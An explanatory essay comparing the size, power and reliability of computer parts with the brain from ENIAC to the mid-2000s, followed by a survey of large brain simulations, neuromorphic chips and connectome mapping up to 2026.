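Von Neumann and McCulloch both thought the voltage per millimetre was about the same in a tube as in a neuron. Dennard's rules also keep it constant as transistors shrink, but at a much higher level. His larger transistor had 20 volts across 100 nanometres of insulator, or 200,000 volts per millimetre, about 10,000 times the field in von Neumann's tube. If engineers had shrunk the tube's one-millimetre gap to 100 nanometres and kept its field the same, they would have had only about two thousandths of a volt to control the tube. The random energy of electrons at room temperature corresponds to 26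 thousandths of a volt, so thermal noise would have hidden the signal. By 2006 the insulator in transistors was about a nanometre thick, thinner than the membrane of a nerve cell.

Von Neumann also worried about reliability. He called a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in a billion operations, and calculated that a fast computer would need parts that failed less than once in a trillion. If a tenth of the transistors in the 2004 Pentium switched on each clock tick, they would switch about 3 × 10²¹ times a day in total. Such chips commonly ran for days without a noticeable error, so their parts were at least a billion times as reliable as he had required. A machine with billions of parts no longer needed the spare copies that earlier writers had allowed for.

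### The parts compared

The next table compares single parts from 1946 to the mid-2000s. The volume is that of the part in its own case, or its share of the chip's case, without sockets, boards or coolers. The energy is the power per part divided by the clock rate. The 1960 row uses Halacy's allowance of a tenth of a watt per transistor and the rated speed of the transistors in the PDP-1, an early transistor computer.

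| Part | Volume | Clock ticks a second | Power | Energy per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC tube, 1946 | 70 cm³ | 100,000 | 7.5 W | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ J |
| Transistor, 1960 | 0.4 cm³ | 5 million | 0.1 W | 2 × 10⁻⁸ J |
| Intel 4004, 1971 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ cm³ | 740,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ W | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ J |
| Pentium 4, 2004 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ cm³ | 2.8 billion | 7 × 10⁻⁷ W | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ J |

The 4004 carried out roughly 100,000 instructions per second, and each took at least eight clock ticks, so the clock rate of 0.1 megahertz that McGill University lists is too low. The 4004 was slower than the transistors of 1960 because its makers chose a type of transistor that was cheap and compact rather than fast.

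From the first row to the last, volume fell by a factor of 1.6 billion but power by a factor of only about 10 million, so each cubic centimetre of parts gave off about 150 times as much heat. By the mid-2000s, each transistor, including its share of the chip's case, took up a third of the brain's volume per nerve cell, assuming ten billion nerve cells. But the Pentium's heat sink and fan added about half a litre, which raised the volume per transistor to about thirty times the volume per nerve cell.

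Memory shrank even more.

| Date | Memory | Volume per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, whole machine | 93 litres |
| 1960 | PDP-1 with magnetic cores, whole machine | 40 cm³ |
| 1971 | Intel 1103 memory chip, in its case | 6 × 10⁻⁴ cm³ |
| 2005 | 512-megabit memory chip, in its case | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm³ |
| 2005 | 500-gigabyte desktop disk | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm³ |

The first two rows cover the whole computer and the others cover only the memory device, so the drop between 1960 and 1971 looks steeper than it was.

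### Dividing the fall among its causes

The largest drop in size is from a vacuum-tube memory as big as the Moon to a wristwatch. Von Neumann estimated the brain's memory at 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, which at ENIAC's 93 litres per bit would take up about 2 × 10²⁴ times the volume of the watch. Several changes multiply together to give that factor, so they are easiest to compare as powers of ten, whose exponents add. A factor of a thousand, or 10³, counts as three.

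On the disks of 2005, von Neumann's bits would fill about 27,000 cubic metres, a cube 30 metres on a side. The change in hardware alone therefore accounts for 15 powers of ten of the reduction in volume.

Replacing von Neumann's figure for the brain's memory with Moravec's 10¹⁴ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, shrinks the machine by another 5.5 powers of ten. It would then need 200 disks with a total volume of 78 litres, less than a single bit took up in ENIAC.

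A stack of 78 litres is still 6,200 times the volume of a watch. The last 3.8 powers of ten of the reduction come from describing a machine that nobody could build in 2005. At one doubling in density every two years, memory would have needed 25 years to shrink that much. It took about 20, since memory cards on sale by 2026 can fit the stack's capacity into the volume of a watch. Anyone who repeats the calculation with 2026 hardware can therefore attribute this last part of the reduction to hardware as well.

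The split depends heavily on the starting point, as the table shows. A minus sign means that the figure for the brain rose, which made the machine larger.

| Starting machine | Total fall, in powers of ten | Hardware by 2005 | Figure for the brain | Hardware after 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's bits in ENIAC | 24.3 | 15.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Von Neumann's bits on 1950s tape | 14.9 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
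| McCulloch's bits in ENIAC | 16.9 | 15.0 | −1.9 | 3.8 |
| Operations a second, with ENIACs | 15.2 | 8.9 | −1.7 | 8.0 |
| One part per nerve cell, with ENIAC's tubes | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers had stopped storing bits in vacuum tubes by the mid-1950s, and that change accounts for more than nine of the 15 powers of ten in the first row. If the comparison starts with magnetic tape instead, the lower estimate for the brain contributes about as much to the reduction as half a century of better hardware.

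The lower figure is also the weakest part of the calculation, because estimates of human memory did not fall steadily. Moravec's estimate is eighty times McCulloch's 1949 figure of 10¹³ bits, so a comparison that starts with McCulloch shows the estimates rising. With Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits, a brain's memory would have fitted in a tenth of a cubic centimetre of 2005 disk storage, and a watch would have had room for the memories of more than a hundred brains.

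### Counting operations instead

Von Neumann's figures for nerve cells imply that the brain performs 2 × 10¹² operations a second. McGill University gives ENIAC's speed as about 6,000 additions a second. If one addition stands for one response of a nerve cell, matching the brain would take 330 million ENIACs, with a total volume of about 22 cubic kilometres, the size of a mountain rather than a moon.

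A desktop computer of 2005 with a Pentium 4 took up about 40 litres and carried out roughly 3 billion instructions a second. Per litre, it did about 800 million times as much work as ENIAC, a gain of 8.9 powers of ten. But Moravec's figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ instructions a second, is 50 times the one that von Neumann's numbers imply, which offsets 1.7 of those powers. Matching Moravec's figure would have required 33,000 desktop computers, or about 1,300 cubic metres. That is eight powers of ten larger than the watch, a gap that makes up more than half of the whole fall in volume. With Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the gap is more than ten powers of ten.

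The forecast of a wristwatch-sized brain was therefore much bolder about speed than about memory. By 2025, smartwatches had covered about half of those eight powers of ten.

Speed lags behind storage mainly because of heat. A stored bit on a disk or a memory card needs no power until something reads it, so makers can pack bits as tightly as they can print them. But every operation gives off heat, and since the mid-2000s the energy per operation has fallen more slowly than the size of the parts. Without their coolers, boards and power supplies, the 33,000 Pentiums would have fitted into less than 190 litres, but they would have given off 3 megawatts of heat.

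## What brain simulations have needed, 2005 to 2026

In October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating a network with as many neurons as a human brain. According to his account, quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the network had 100 billion neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses. His 27 processors took 50 days to compute one second of brain activity. He could use so few because the simulation ran 4.3 million times slower than a brain.

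The table lists this and later simulations. Simple neuron models calculate little more than a cell's voltage and when it fires. Detailed ones also calculate the currents along the cell's branches. The power figures are approximate and mostly assume full load. The figure in the first row assumes 200 watts per PC.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Power | Seconds of computing per second of brain activity |
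|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, 27 PC processors | 100 billion | nearly 10¹⁵ | simple | 5 kW | 4.3 million |
| 2009, IBM Blue Gene/P | 1.6 billion | 9 × 10¹² | simple | 1.1 MW | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2012, IBM Sequoia | 530 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | simple | 7.9 MW | 1,542 |
| 2013, K computer | 1.7 billion | 10¹³ | simple | 12 MW | 2,400 |
| 2025, Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | detailed | 27 MW | 32 |
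| 2025, 32 graphics processors, part of macaque cortex | 4.1 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | simple | 10 kW | 15 |
| 2026, LineShine | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ | simple | 34 MW | not reported |

### A quadrillion synapses on 27 processors

Izhikevich's run processed more than 10,000 terabytes of data, according to TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity*. That is ten bytes per synapse, and far more than 27 PCs could hold in memory. So he had the program recalculate the connections at every step, using a fixed rule that gave the same connections each time, instead of storing them.

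The method works only if the synapses never change. *Large brain simulations* explains that this version of the model had no plasticity, the changes in synaptic strength that let a brain learn. Izhikevich and his colleagues offered this version as a benchmark of the resources a brain-sized model needs.

Running the same model in real time would have taken 117 million processors. If each were in its own PC, drawing 200 watts and taking up 40 litres, the PCs would have drawn 23 gigawatts and filled more than four Empire State Buildings.

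### The "cat-scale" dispute

Dharmendra Modha led a project at IBM to design brain-like computers for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter* (2009), he announced a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses. By IBM's figures, a cat's cortex has fewer of both, about 760 million neurons and 6 trillion synapses. The simulation won a Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

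IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that the neuroscientist Henry Markram called the work a hoax in an open letter a few days later. Markram directed the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was building much more detailed models. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his complaint that IBM had used "point neurons", with "no branches; no detailed ion channels". Modha had already conceded that the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function".

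*When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) says the real disagreement is over what it means to model a cat's brain. IBM ran about 11,000 neurons on each processor. Blue Brain had used 8,192 processors for 10,000 neurons, or nearly one processor per neuron. At that ratio, a cat's cortex would have needed more than 600 million processors. "Cat-scale" accurately described the number of parts, but it also suggested a machine that could do what a cat does. Markram encouraged a similar mistake that year by saying his team could build a human brain in ten years, which it did not do.

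Another popular figure from the project was wrong even as a count. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) reported that 147,456 processors had simulated that share of the brain's neurons and synapses. The percentage fits a second IBM model, with 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, when compared with IBM's totals for the human cortex alone, 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses. The whole brain has 86 billion neurons, so the model had about 1 percent as many.

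### A real-time machine in 2012

IBM's next large simulation had more neurons than a human brain. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012), in *10^14*, simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, a 96-rack supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The neurons were very simple, and each had only about 256 synapses instead of thousands. The team was testing a chip design and stated that it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

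The run was 1,542 times slower than real time, so a machine that kept up with a brain would need 1,542 Sequoias:

> 1,542 × 96 racks = 148,000 racks
>
> 1,542 × 7.9 megawatts = 12 gigawatts

Each rack took up about 3.4 cubic metres. Packed together without aisles, 148,000 of them would fill half the Empire State Building. With aisles like Sequoia's, they would cover about 60 football pitches. Modha (2014), in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, gives the same 12 gigawatts and compares it with the brain's 20 watts. Niagara Falls, McCulloch's comparison, could supply only about a quarter of the 12 gigawatts.

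Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that 1,542 times as much hardware would run 1,542 times as fast. In practice, a larger machine spends more of its time passing messages.

### The power station returns

Popular Science's *How Much Power Does The Human Brain Require To Operate?* (2009) also compared the brain's requirements with a power station. It said that a robot with a processor as smart as a human brain would need at least 10 megawatts, the output of a small hydroelectric plant. It credited Kwabena Boahen, a computer scientist at Stanford, and referred readers to Discover's *Brain-Like Chip May Solve Computers' Big Problem*, which had made the same comparison but gave a figure of 10 to 20 megawatts.

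The Discover article also said that a desktop computer uses a million times as much energy per calculation as the brain. A million times the brain's 20 watts is 20 megawatts, so the estimate probably came from this multiplication rather than from a simulation. Boahen was arguing for Neurogrid, his own low-power alternative. Stanford describes it as about the size of an iPad and able to simulate a million neurons.

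Estimates based on simulations were far higher. *AHaH Computing* used IBM's 2009 simulation to calculate that simulating a human cortex in real time would take more than 7 gigawatts. It assumed that each processor drew 20 watts, or 2.9 megawatts for the whole machine, but the racks drew about 1.1 megawatts. With that figure, the same method should give a little under 3 gigawatts. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* cites an estimate of 10 gigawatts for the simulations that IBM hoped to run.

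*Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* repeats a projection that simulating a human-sized cortex would take an exascale computer (10¹⁸ operations a second) and 500 megawatts, as much power as a quarter of a million households use. Exascale computers turned out to need much less power. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists the Chinese machine LineShine at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and 42.2 megawatts. However, arithmetic speed had never been the main obstacle to simulating a brain.

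### Why memory and messages set the size

Little of the work in a brain simulation is arithmetic, as a run on Japan's K computer shows. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) describes a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses that took 40 minutes to simulate one second. The neurons in a slightly larger version, described in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014), fired about 4.5 times a second. At that rate, the synapses in RIKEN's network would carry 47 trillion signals for each second of brain activity. K could perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second, enough over 40 minutes for half a million operations per signal. Carlsmith's most generous allowance for a synapse was about a hundred operations per signal. The program also had to update the neurons and adjust the synapses,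 but most of K's arithmetic capacity must have gone unused.

Its memory, however, was full. The simulation used about a petabyte (a million gigabytes), or nearly 100 bytes for each synapse. A synapse that could learn needed only 24 bytes, and one with a fixed strength needed 16. Much of the rest was used to keep track of where the connections were.

Kunkel and colleagues explain why this takes so much memory. If a neuron connects to 10,000 others scattered at random over 100,000 processor cores, most cores hold none of its targets, and nearly all the others hold just one. When the neuron fires, each core has to check whether it holds any of the targets, so it needs an index of the neurons that have targets there and a separate list of targets for each of them. A list with a single entry can take up more memory than the entry itself. A more compact way of storing these lists cut the memory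 needed on about 100,000 cores to less than a third.

Sending the spikes is a second difficulty, because the messages are tiny and have many destinations. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured an average message size of 357 bytes in their brain-sized simulation on LineShine. The network reaches full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes, so sending these separately would have used about 4 percent of its capacity. The simulation ran nearly 300,000 processes at once, and each had to reach 19,000 others on average.

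Feng and colleagues bundled messages that were going the same way. They also used the time a real spike takes to travel down an axon. If a spike is due to arrive several simulated milliseconds later, the computer can send it any time before then, while the processors do other work. On smaller parts of the machine, these changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast. Even so, the full simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 1 percent of the processors' theoretical maximum.

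Adding processors eventually stops helping, because each one has less to calculate but still has to exchange messages with the others. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, efficiency was 93 percent on 9,216 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) and 71 percent on 18,432. *How Amdahl’s Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* argues that because of such limits, machines built from ordinary processors will never simulate a whole brain, least of all in real time. Under Amdahl’s Law, if even a millionth of a program's work can't be divided among processors, no number of them can make it run more than a million times as fast as it does on one.

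LineShine has since run a network with as many neurons as a whole brain, but its model includes neither learning nor development. The argument was about simulations that include both, so the run does not refute it.

### From a third of the cortex to a whole brain

K's memory had filled up at 1.86 billion neurons with random connections. A later paper, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, fitted 6.04 billion neurons on the same computer, more than a third of the number in the human cortex. It divided the cortex into tiles and assigned each tile to one node. Most connections in the cortex are short, so most spikes traveled only within a tile or to a nearby one.

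By 2024 a Chinese team had simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Their model, the Digital Brain, saved memory by not storing information about individual synapses, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025).

Golosio and colleagues wanted to store every synapse. They estimated that JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, about as many as the human cortex has. The largest network they actually simulated had 230 million neurons and ran on 1,024 graphics processors of another machine. To estimate the memory for larger networks, they had four processes build their shares of the network as if thousands of others were doing the same. This method shows how much memory each processor needs, but not how fast the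 network would run, because no spikes pass between the parts.

LineShine's model of 2026 had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Like Izhikevich, Feng and colleagues regenerated the synapses when they needed them. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a smaller index cut memory use by 78 percent. The whole model still needed at least 4,608 nodes with a total of 2.7 petabytes of memory. That is close to the 3.6 petabytes Modha had estimated for a computer comparable to the brain in Scientific American's *Computers have a lot to learn from the human brain, engineers say*. He expected computers to simulate the brain by 2018.

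The 4,608 nodes fill 18 cabinets of 256 nodes each. If these are as large as IBM's racks, they take up about 60 cubic metres, slightly less than ENIAC. A computer the size of ENIAC can therefore now hold a simple model of every neuron in a human brain, although it runs the model slowly. The runs took nearly 50 minutes of computing, but Feng and colleagues do not say how much brain activity that covered, so nobody can work out from their paper how large a real-time version would be.

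Simulating neurons in more detail takes a far larger machine. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Each second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one in real time would take about 300,000 times as much hardware and 8 terawatts of power. That is more than twice the world's average electricity output. Scaling by synapses instead gives 3.4 terawatts, which is about equal to that output.

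### Chips that work like the model

A supercomputer wastes much of its energy moving data between memory and processors. IBM's TrueNorth, the chip whose design the 2012 run had tested, avoids much of this by keeping each group of neurons next to its synapses. According to Modha, the chip has a million neurons, 256 million synapses and 5.4 billion transistors, and runs on 70 milliwatts. That is 5,400 transistors per neuron, while the estimates of the 1950s had allowed one.

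The chip and IBM's simulator produce the same spikes, so their hardware can be compared directly. The network that Sequoia simulated would fit on about 509,000 chips. Modha planned racks of 4,096 chips that would each draw about 4 kilowatts. 124 of these racks could run the network in real time on half a megawatt, a 24,000th of the power needed by enough Sequoias to match that speed. Each neuron would still have only 256 synapses, and their strengths could not change through learning.

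The project's original target was much smaller. According to *Dharmendra Modha Mimics Brain's Efficiency*, IBM aimed to fit 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses into a two-litre package that used one kilowatt. No one has come near this. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 system the size of a microwave oven, has up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2.6 kilowatts. Matching the brain's neuron count would take 75 of these systems, but matching 100 trillion synapses would take about 780, which would draw about 2 megawatts.

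*Optoelectronic intelligence* proposes a machine, still unbuilt, that would use light to carry signals between very cold circuits. With 10 billion neurons, it would fit in a cube two metres on a side and give off only 10 kilowatts. But like Buck's cryotrons, it would need refrigeration, which could raise the total power to 10 megawatts.

### The missing wiring diagram

None of these machines reproduced the behaviour of a human brain, and a faster computer would not have changed that. The neurons on K were connected at random, and RIKEN said the run was not meant to provide new insight into the brain. The University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain* points out that nobody knows exactly how each neuron behaves or what it connects to.

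Feng and colleagues divided the cortex into 18,432 small blocks and used brain scans to estimate how strongly each block connects to every other. An average block contains about 870,000 neurons, and the scans cannot show which of them are connected, so the program chose the individual connections at random to fit the estimates. In the rest of the brain, the average block contained 46 million neurons.

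They left out learning because biologists don't yet know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain. They also acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not match the signals brain scanners record, and hope better models of blood flow will close the gap.

Mapping every connection in a human brain would take far more data than any of these simulations used. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The images took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need nearly 2 million petabytes, about 700,000 times the memory that LineShine needed for its model. The work also needs people, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

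In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fruit fly's brain with more than 100,000 simple neurons, using a map of the real brain's connections. It correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and set off feeding. LineShine's model has more than half a million times as many neurons, but researchers can use the fly model to learn about a real animal's behaviour because its connections come from one.

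### Why researchers simulate large networks anyway

One argument for large models is that small ones leave out too much. Kunkel and colleagues point out that a neuron in the cortex gets only about half its inputs from nearby neurons, so a small model has to replace the other half with random or constant signals. Many mental tasks also involve several distant areas of the brain, and only a large model can include them all. These are good reasons to simulate whole areas together, but doing so does not require as many neurons as the human brain has.

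Feng and colleagues hope to use their network to study diseases. They ran one version under normal conditions and another set up to imitate epilepsy, in which the firing was more irregular and clustered. Researchers could use such a model to test drugs or make changes that would be too dangerous in a patient. So far, the model has produced different patterns of firing, but it would have to predict something about real patients before a doctor could rely on it.

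The benefits for engineers are better established. Modha's team used its simulator to check TrueNorth's design and write programs for the chip before the factory delivered any. JARA's *Ready for Exascale* quotes Mitsuhisa Sato, a computer scientist at RIKEN, who similarly wanted software to be ready to use exascale computers from their first day.

Better software and hardware have also made smaller models much faster to run. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* describes a simulation of the visual areas of a macaque's cortex that took about 12 minutes for each second of activity on a rack of 1,024 nodes. Golosio and colleagues later ran the same model on 32 graphics processors in about 15 seconds for each second of activity.
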